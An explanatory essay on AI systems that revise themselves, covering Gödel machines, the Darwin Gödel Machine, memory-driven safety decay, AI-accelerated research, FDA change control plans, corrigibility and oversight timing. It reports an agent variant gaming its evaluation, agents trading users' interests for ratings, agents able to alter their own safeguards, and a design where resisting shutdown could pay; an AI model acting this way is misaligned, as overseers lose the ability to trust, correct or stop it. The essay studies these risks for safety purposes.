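Suppose the machine earns one point every 10 steps. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps, after which the machine would earn one point every 5 steps. With 100,000 steps left, its expected score is 10,000 points without the rewrite and 19,800 with it. With only 1,500 steps left, the expected score is 150 points without the rewrite and 100 with it, so there is no proof in favour of switching.

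The "do not switch" side of the inequality must also include any better rewrite that the search might find later, so proving the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting. This is Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent.

The axioms also have to be right. If they describe the hardware wrongly or reward the wrong thing, the machine will make provable improvements towards the wrong end, much as a proof that the Apollo throttle code matched its interface document would have enforced the wrong engine lag. The machine also has to reject any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful with its available time and memory.

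### The Löbian obstacle

A harder problem arises when the machine replaces its own proof searcher or builds a successor that reasons as well as it does. Suppose agent A may act only if it can prove from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to switch on agent B, which has the same axioms and follows the same rule. A cannot list B's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that B takes only actions T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that B's actions are therefore safe.

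The argument fails at its second step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement P and any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P

If a formal system T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as an agent's resulting inability to trust successors that share its axioms.

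Airbus and the Darlington engineers never faced this obstacle, because people and separate tools checked their control programs, and the programs did not have to prove that their own checkers were sound.

One partial answer is to give A an extra axiom stating that T is sound, and to give B only T. A can then trust B, but B would have to build a successor weaker than itself, so each generation can prove less. Another is to prove a narrower claim. Schmidhuber points out that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes.

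A third answer is to have the agent reason in probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider an agent that decides in advance what it will do in every possible situation. For every plan that includes a self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without one. If the outcome depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

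No powerful agent could work out its whole future in advance, however. For an agent that decides one step at a time, Demski and colleagues need a further assumption, roughly that choices that each look best on their own also fit together. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe their results as sketches. The theorems also do not rule out that an agent indifferent between changing and staying the same will change, and an agent that did keep its goals would also keep any bad ones.

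### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent built on a language model cannot prove that a new tool will help, because that depends on how the model was trained and what task it faces, and nobody has axioms for that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with benchmark tests and kept an archive of earlier versions so that the search could return to them.

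The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scores and agents with few offspring.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
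4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the system discards it.
5. Promising agents attempt 50 more tasks, and the best attempt another 140.
6. The system adds every working agent to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and, according to the paper, incurred significant costs for access to the models. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, with the agents using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. The changes were practical: viewing a file by line numbers, making several attempts at a task, and having a model choose the best one.

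Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

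The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when improved agents made the later changes, and by 19 when the unimproved first agent made all of them. Recursive improvement therefore accounted for 11 points, less than the headline result suggests. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change held back everything after it.

The gains also carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, against 19 for the first agent. After a similar swap on Polyglot, the best agent barely improved on the first, scoring 36.8 per cent against 35.6.

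The developers also reported that one variant gamed its evaluation.

### Successors with fewer fixed parts

Scores have risen since then. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects several, all on subsets of SWE-bench. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 design that edits its whole codebase, went from 17 to 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues reached 56.7 per cent on 60 tasks, and Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 per cent on 60 tasks with a much newer language model. Because the task sets and models differ, the figures cannot be used to rank the methods, and part of the increase probably comes from better models.

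Some successors make better use of the search's results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems used one agent's attempt.

Other systems can modify parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed, and this matters more for safety. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), so there is no natural pause in which someone could check the new version. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents and their evaluators evolve together. The system's developers regard the work as preliminary, according to the University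 of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

A changing evaluator can keep the tests from becoming too easy. But if both the agent and its test change, a higher score doesn't show that the agent has improved unless someone keeps an old test for comparison. AIDE², another recent system, instead keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

### Safety lost as agents revise themselves

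Coding scores would not show whether an agent had become more willing to do harm. Researchers have tested for this change most directly by keeping the language model fixed and letting only the agent's memory grow, so any change in behaviour must come from the memory.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) used two memory systems, one that learns from past tasks before the test and one that keeps learning as it works. In a simulated household, agents gained experience on harmless tasks and then received harmful instructions. Other agents gained experience by navigating websites and then faced a web-safety test. The study measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carried out, before and after it built up its memory. The study reports that accumulated experience can weaken safety. A plausible reason is that a memory full of completed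 tasks contains few examples of refusing, which encourages the agent to act.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) ran a similar comparison with requests for harmful code and found that agents became less safe as they accumulated experience. In another test, several language models gave unsafe responses only when they had records of past successes and failures. For part of that test, the researchers wrote the records themselves, so it is better evidence that memory can make an agent unsafe than of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The study also found agents that learned to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. For example, a customer service agent might learn from its records that refunds earn good ratings and start giving them to people who had only asked a question.

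In one experiment, an agent's safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed. Anyone who tested the agent at round 50 and assumed the trend would continue would have approved it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also reports that safety alignment weakened in models that updated their own weights through self-training, and that new vulnerabilities appeared when agents created and reused tools.

Agents can also lose skills. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents became worse at old tasks as they adapted to new ones, whether they changed their workflows, their collections of skills and tools, their model weights or their memories. A safeguard that depends on a skill, such as recognising a dangerous command, could presumably weaken in the same way, though the study did not test this.

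These results complicate the aviation approach of approving only frozen models. The memory experiments and the Darwin Gödel Machine all used models that were frozen in that sense, yet the agents' behaviour changed. A regulator would also have to freeze such an agent's memory, tools and surrounding code to keep it as it was at approval.

### AI in the development of its successors

The largest revisions of AI systems happen inside the companies that make them, where AI now helps build the next model. This is a slower and less direct kind of self-revision, because people still decide what to train and release. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google.

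The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

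METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend but not most of the reasons for attributing it to AI.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The documentation for its new model Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model has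 probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's expected progress and the second concerns a single model.

How much faster AI makes the researchers themselves is less certain. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and nothing else became faster, a standard economic formula gives

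8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Researchers would then work about 2.8 times as fast. The figure is lower if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the model. Cotra, who also works at METR but not on its assessment, worked backwards from the overall doubling. If researchers' ideas are only one source of progress and need computing power to test, researchers would have to work perhaps four to nine times as fast to double the pace. She settled on about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The range is wide because every figure depends on an assumption about what limits research besides labour.

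### How the three conditions apply

#### Bounded scope

The Gödel machine has almost none. Its rewrites may change everything except a few parts reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was much more restricted. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it could not change the host computer, with time limits and little network access. It could not alter its language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. These limits controlled what the agent could reach, but its own Python code could in principle become any program. The paper's ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests, in the scope of self-improvement, which leaves some doubt about how well the researchers protected the tests from the agents.

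The sandbox's limits were acceptable because nobody used the agents for real work. A working programmer's agent needs access to real code and usually to a network, so the same limits would make it much less useful.

#### Checks after each change

Nobody has formally verified any of the agents built so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine checked its agents by their scores on coding tasks, which included no safety test. The scores were also fairly imprecise. If the 200 tasks were a random sample, an agent able to solve half of all such tasks would usually score between 43 and 57 per cent. With 60 tasks, the range would be 37 to 63 per cent. The check can therefore catch a badly broken agent but not one that has become slightly worse.

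Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety tasks to the benchmark, which would help. But passing 200 safety tests without a failure would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails less than about 1.5 per cent of the time, and the result would be out of date after the next rewrite. A self-revising agent also improves only what its tests measure, much as an adaptive controller can reduce its measured error while becoming unstable.

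#### Human override

Stopping the Darwin Gödel Machine was easy and safe, because an interrupted search harms nobody. The researchers monitored the changes and could stop the process, but they did not have to approve each change in advance. The archive let them return to any earlier version. It could not have undone an agent's actions outside the sandbox, which is another reason the sandbox mattered.

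Schmidhuber's design has no provision for human override. Its utility function includes the reward the machine would earn by extending its own life, so a rewrite that made the machine harder to switch off might be provably useful.

An operator can clear an agent's memory, which should restore its earlier behaviour if nothing else has changed. But the agent would lose anything useful it had learned, and the operator must first notice the problem. Agents with separate memories also have no common version that an operator could withdraw.

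A company can withdraw a model, but that does not remove any code the model wrote or training data it prepared for its successor. The power to stop also belongs almost entirely to the company. METR could inspect, question and publish, but had no authority to pause anything. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the US government has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September, when METR was still measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

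### Revision against review

| System | How often it changes | How long review takes |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington's first shutdown software | Never, under its first licence | About 35 person-years |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A new agent about every four hours | Tests run automatically; reading the code takes longer |
| Agent with a growing memory | Potentially after every task | A full safety test would have to follow each change |
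| Anthropic's models | Two new models about six weeks apart in autumn 2026 | 11 weeks for METR's assessment |

At one working day per agent, an engineer would need 16 weeks to review the 80 agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run. That delay would do little harm, because the agents stayed in their sandbox, and someone who wanted to use the best one would only have to review it and the changes leading to it. Slow review becomes dangerous when a change takes effect before anyone has checked it, as each new gain did on the X-15. When agents alter their tools or memory during a task, those changes also take effect unchecked by default.

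AI companies fall in between. They can hold back a release until they have tested the model, but staff may already be using it internally to build the next one. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At twice its old pace, Anthropic made as much progress during the team's 11 weeks of work as it once did in 22.

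Assessments have gone out of date quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that in late September, the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The documentation for a Haiku model gave a figure of about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9 in METR's November report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

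Reviewers can also use AI to work faster, and METR used it for much of its data analysis. This helps most with work that people can spot-check, such as calculations. A model used to evaluate its own successor may have the same faults as the successor, just as identical flight computers have the same faults as each other.

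## Rules and proposals for bounding AI that changes itself

Reviewers fall behind when they must reassess an AI after every revision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids this for some medical AI by agreeing in advance what a manufacturer may change and how it must test each change. Proposals for more general AI include mathematical guarantees, simpler guards around the AI, and goals that give it no reason to resist a shutdown. Some researchers argue that nobody can verify an AI that is free to rewrite itself, but their argument depends on how much freedom the AI has.

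### Approving changes in advance

FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change requires a new submission. A December 2022 law created an exception for manufacturers that submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

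FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance and not binding, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
2. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
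3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks down.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer has to answer two questions. Is this change in the plan, and did we make and test it as the protocol requires? If both answers are yes, the manufacturer records the change and releases it. Otherwise it will probably need new approval, and selling a significantly changed device without that approval is illegal. FDA illustrates the rule with hypothetical devices:

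| Device | Change | New approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps detection within an agreed margin | No |
| Alarm for unstable patients | The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Yes |
| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | No |
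| Adviser on ventilator settings | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard | Yes |
| Skin lesion analyser | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | No |
| Skin lesion analyser | A version for patients instead of doctors | Yes |

The patient alarm shows that even an improvement can fall outside a plan. The agreed tests measured how well the model detects instability, so they provide no evidence of how well it predicts instability.

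FDA says it will also consider plans for updates that software makes automatically or that differ from one hospital to another, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates. This goes further than the aviation guidance, which covers only frozen models. But a manufacturer will generally have to return to FDA to change the plan itself, including its limits on how the device can change.

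### Fibresolve and its first update

FDA (2025) cleared a plan of this kind on 7 November 2025 for Fibresolve, software made by the California company Imvaria. Fibresolve analyses a CT scan of the lungs and reports whether it suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use the result alongside other evidence when deciding whether to do an invasive test such as a biopsy.

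The plan permits three kinds of change. Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function, as long as it keeps the original inputs. For each change, the company must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original approval. The intended patients, users and purpose stay the same.

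*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria. Version 2 adds a second neural network that combines the scan with age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

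The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 correctly identified three more patients with the disease and three more without it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is too small to show that version 2 is better. The plan required only evidence that the new version was not worse by more than 10 percentage points, and both intervals lie well above −10.

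A margin like this could let quality slip over several updates. A version that was really four points worse would usually pass the comparison, and five such updates in a row would lower quality by 20 points. To prevent this, the protocol also sets fixed minimums. Every version must be shown to identify more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and more than 80 per cent of those without it.

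Repeated testing on the same patients is harder to guard against. Suppose Imvaria tested 20 new versions, all exactly as good as version 1, on these 300 people, with chance affecting each result independently. Given the uncertainty in this comparison, the best of them would by luck alone appear about five points better at finding the disease. This hardly matters for one planned update. But a system that wrote and tested its own updates every day would soon be selecting versions that scored well by chance, so its evaluators would need a steady supply of new patients.

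### Few plans and narrow devices

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 per cent, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers think manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. They also found that only 72 per cent of the public descriptions of the plans covered all four elements they looked for.

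The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined at the first assessment. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents change control plans as the main regulatory route for medical agents that keep learning after approval. That may be optimistic. Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer. But an agent that reads records, orders tests and builds up a memory could change in ways the plan didn't list, and it may have no single error rate to compare. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the plans but leaves open whether FDA's approach will still work for adaptive and generative devices.

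### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would replace the list of permitted changes with a mathematical limit on the system's effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

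Suppose an AI decides when to pump water into a 100-litre tank and keeps rewriting its own program to make better use of cheap electricity. In the world model, the level L changes each minute by the amount pumped in, q, minus the amount people draw off, d:

next level = L + q − d, with 0 ≤ q ≤ 5 and d ≥ 0

The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The verifier can prove this for any program that follows the rule of pumping nothing when L is above 95. If L is 95 or less, the next level is at most 95 + 5 = 100. If L is between 95 and 100, the level cannot rise. The proof still holds however the AI rewrites the rest of its program, as long as it keeps this rule.

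The proof guarantees safety only if the model is accurate, as with the braking distances on Line 14. If the real pump delivers 6 litres a minute, a tank at 95 litres can overflow.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the idea much more widely, to software, hardware and the institutions that use them. Its approach relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. A powerful, untrusted AI could design a system and write the proof, and a small, trusted program could then check it without needing to know how the AI found the proof or what its goals were.

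#### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols. A proof about the physical world also needs accurate rules and accurate data about the starting conditions, and neither exists for many of the dangers people worry about most. Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and doubts that AI will fill the gap soon enough to help.

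Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete account of the laws behind ordinary experience, the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity, and that engineers build reliable simplified models on top of it. More practically, he argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems. Engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify, leaving out whatever they cannot model.

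The appeal to fundamental physics is weak. Even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate from them what a new molecule will do in a human body. Engineers use different approximations for fluids, metals and electronics, and rely on measurements to know where each one works. The reply about design is much stronger, and Line 14's closed track is a good example.

That reply works best when the aim is to protect a system that people have designed. For example, engineers could prove that the software in a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. To prove that nothing the machine makes could ever harm anyone, they would need a model of human biology. Similarly, they could prove that a program resists attack, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's computer would require a description of every computer it might contact.

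Omohundro has described the goal more narrowly, as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That would be valuable, but it would not guarantee how the AI behaves elsewhere. Omohundro also accepts that the period before verified systems replace existing ones could be very dangerous, and that an AI might hide outside the protected infrastructure.

#### Where the difficulty lies now

In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI systems have reached that level and now write computer-checked proofs of research results. This weakens the old objection that proof costs too much, since AI could now do much of the work engineers did by hand at Darlington.

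Dickson's main objection still holds, because a better prover does not make a world model more accurate or a specification more complete. It may even make errors in either more dangerous, since people could soon have proofs for many systems whose assumptions no one has carefully checked.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple helped design. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI's decisions through only if they come with a suitable guarantee. Its proposed uses, such as running energy networks, suit the method fairly well, because engineers already have mathematical models of a power grid and can state its limits in numbers.

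### Guards that trust the AI as little as possible

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computing, assume that nobody can understand a large learned system well enough to verify it. They therefore recommend placing little trust in the AI and surrounding it, as the Simplex design does, with layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

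For the water tank, a guard could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 95 litres. It contains no AI, and it works however the scheduling program has changed. It also needs a less detailed world model than the proof does, because it measures the level directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the main difficulty is that, in many settings, a guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A guard on a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles and pedestrians are, and the best way to find them is often to use the same kind of neural network that the guard is supposed to protect against. If both networks were trained on similar images, they may both miss the same pedestrian.

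They suggest several ways to reduce this dependence, including different kinds of sensors, several layers of defence and very narrow operating conditions. A guard can also have an easier task than the main system. For example, a radar can check whether anything solid is ahead without having to recognise a pedestrian. But the car will sometimes brake for a harmless object, and drivers, like F-16 pilots, might then switch the guard off.

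General AI agents make the problem harder, because often only another AI can read everything they do. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA asked in a 2026 discussion paper how AI that supervises other medical AI should itself be evaluated. Unlike a float switch on a separate circuit, an AI agent's safeguards may also be open to tampering by the agent itself. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can read the code of their safeguards and could try to modify it.

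### Giving an AI a reason to accept shutdown

An operator's off switch works only if the AI does not disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked out when an AI that aims to help a person would choose to leave the switch working. In their model, the AI is considering an action but does not know whether the person would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.

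Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise. The person judges it correctly except for a proportion e of the time. Switching off is worth 0, and the other two choices are worth, on average:

- Acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

The AI should wait rather than act when the person's chance of being wrong, e, is less than its own, 1 − p. With p = 0.7 and e = 0.1, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 4. If the AI learns more and p rises to 0.95, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it no longer has a reason to wait.

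This result is less reassuring for an AI that revises itself. The AI becomes more confident as it learns, and people probably judge its actions less accurately as those actions become more complicated. Both changes reduce its reason to defer. A faulty revision that made the AI overconfident would do the same when people most needed the switch. The game also assumes that the AI is trying to serve the person's interests, and an AI that was certain of a mistaken goal would gain nothing by waiting.

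#### Obedience that outweighs the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi, describes a way to make an agent "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The method uses five separate scores rather than relying on the AI's uncertainty. The agent is scored on deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. It adds the scores with weights so unequal that a gain on a less important score can never make up for a loss on a more important one.

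For example, an agent might earn 1,000 points for obeying a shutdown and at most 100 for the whole task. If it ignored the shutdown to finish its work, it would lose 1,000 points and gain at most 100. The task score must be capped, because otherwise a big enough task would outweigh obedience.

Nayebi proves that an agent built in this way is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, even when the agent and the person have different information. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It also allows for imperfectly learned scores, in which case it guarantees only a limit on the probability of a violation.

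In the example, suppose the learned obedience score wrongly gives an act of disobedience 950 of the 1,000 points. Disobeying then loses only 50 points, and finishing the task could gain more. The theorem depends on the learned scores being accurate and on the agent choosing nearly the best action according to them. Anyone applying it to a real model would have to show both. If a revision changed the weights or merged the scores, the theorem would no longer cover the agent.

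### Oversight, control and time

An AI that accepts shutdown commands is safe only if someone issues one in time. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which lawmakers and companies often confuse. Control happens before or during an action and can prevent a failure. Oversight involves setting policy or reviewing what has happened, so that people can detect failures, repair the damage and make a repeat less likely.

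By this definition, Auto GCAS controls an F-16, while METR's assessment of Anthropic was oversight. Both are useful, but a company that calls its monthly log reviews "human control" claims a power to prevent harm that it does not have.

Carlucci and colleagues make time part of their definition of losing control. Inside an AI company, they write, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. As a formula, an override works only if

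time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

People therefore do not have to be faster than every action the AI takes. A review the next day may be soon enough if an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, but if it can delete the only copy of something in a second, the deletion has to be blocked in advance.

Carlucci and colleagues used methods from aviation and other industries to find where delays could arise in a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identified is that a command to stop an agent arrives after the harm. This can happen even if nothing breaks, since the warning may wait in a queue, or staff may recognise the danger but lose time in a slow approval procedure.

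Published figures suggest this is a realistic concern. OpenAI reported that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180 during that delay. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. Both companies described monitoring after a session ends, which makes it oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

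The documents also specified who may extend the use of a model but not who may pause or restrict it. The analysis used only public material, and companies may well have settled this internally.

Some other hazards come from revision itself. When a company switches to a new model, the agents' behaviour changes overnight, but staff may have tuned the monitors to the old model. Over time, agents write more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what is normal. If the agents share a fault, it can become part of the standard that people check them against. Reviewers would then need some tests that the agents had not written, since a faster stop button would not solve this problem.

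### What undecidability rules out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general abilities instead of a single skill. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that such a system will remain safe as it changes itself, and that better engineering will never overcome this limit.

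The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The water tank shows why. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever let the tank overflow. Take an arbitrary program M that has nothing to do with water, and build this one:

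```
run M
keep pumping until the tank overflows
```

The new program causes an overflow only if M eventually finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to self-modification. If the second line instead tells a safe program to rewrite itself into an unsafe one, it is equally impossible in general to decide whether the program will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that appointing another AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself be general and need a supervisor too.

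#### A fixed limit around changing code

Rice's theorem excludes one checker that gives the right answer about every program. It does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, as they have done for train control and parts of flight control software. They can also write the program in a form that makes the proof easy:

```
q = planner(level)
q = min(max(q, 0), 5)
if level > 95:
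    q = 0
```

The planner can be any code, including code that an AI rewrote a minute ago. The remaining lines keep the tank from overflowing whatever the planner returns, so nobody has to answer the impossible question about the planner. This also requires that the planner cannot change those lines or command the pump directly, and that a timer switches off the pump if the planner never finishes.

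Gumbau Mezquita accepts that some cases fall outside the theorem. An algorithm can check properties of a program's text, such as its length. It can also, in principle, check one fixed system with finite memory by going through all its states. That is often impractical, because a system with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states.

#### A proof for each change

The other way to avoid the theorem is to use a checker that may answer "not proved". As in the Gödel machine, a rewrite takes effect only if it comes with a valid proof, but here the proof must show that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe, all later versions are too, to the extent that the specification and world model are accurate.

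A checker that accepts only rewrites the AI can prove safe may also reject some safe ones, which slows the AI's improvement but does not make it less safe. Unlike the Gödel machine's checker, this checker stays fixed and the AI cannot alter it, which avoids the Löbian obstacle.

The argument about an endless series of supervisors does not apply to a fixed checker, because the checker can be less capable than the AI whose proofs it checks.

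Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices, because each one gives up some of the AI's freedom to change, some speed or some exactness. This is fair, but how much the sacrifice matters depends on the AI's job. An AI that may rewrite everything except three lines of pump control gives up almost nothing of value. A general agent that sends messages, spends money and prepares training data for its successor would need a specification of acceptable effects on other people, and nobody knows how to write one, a problem that doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.
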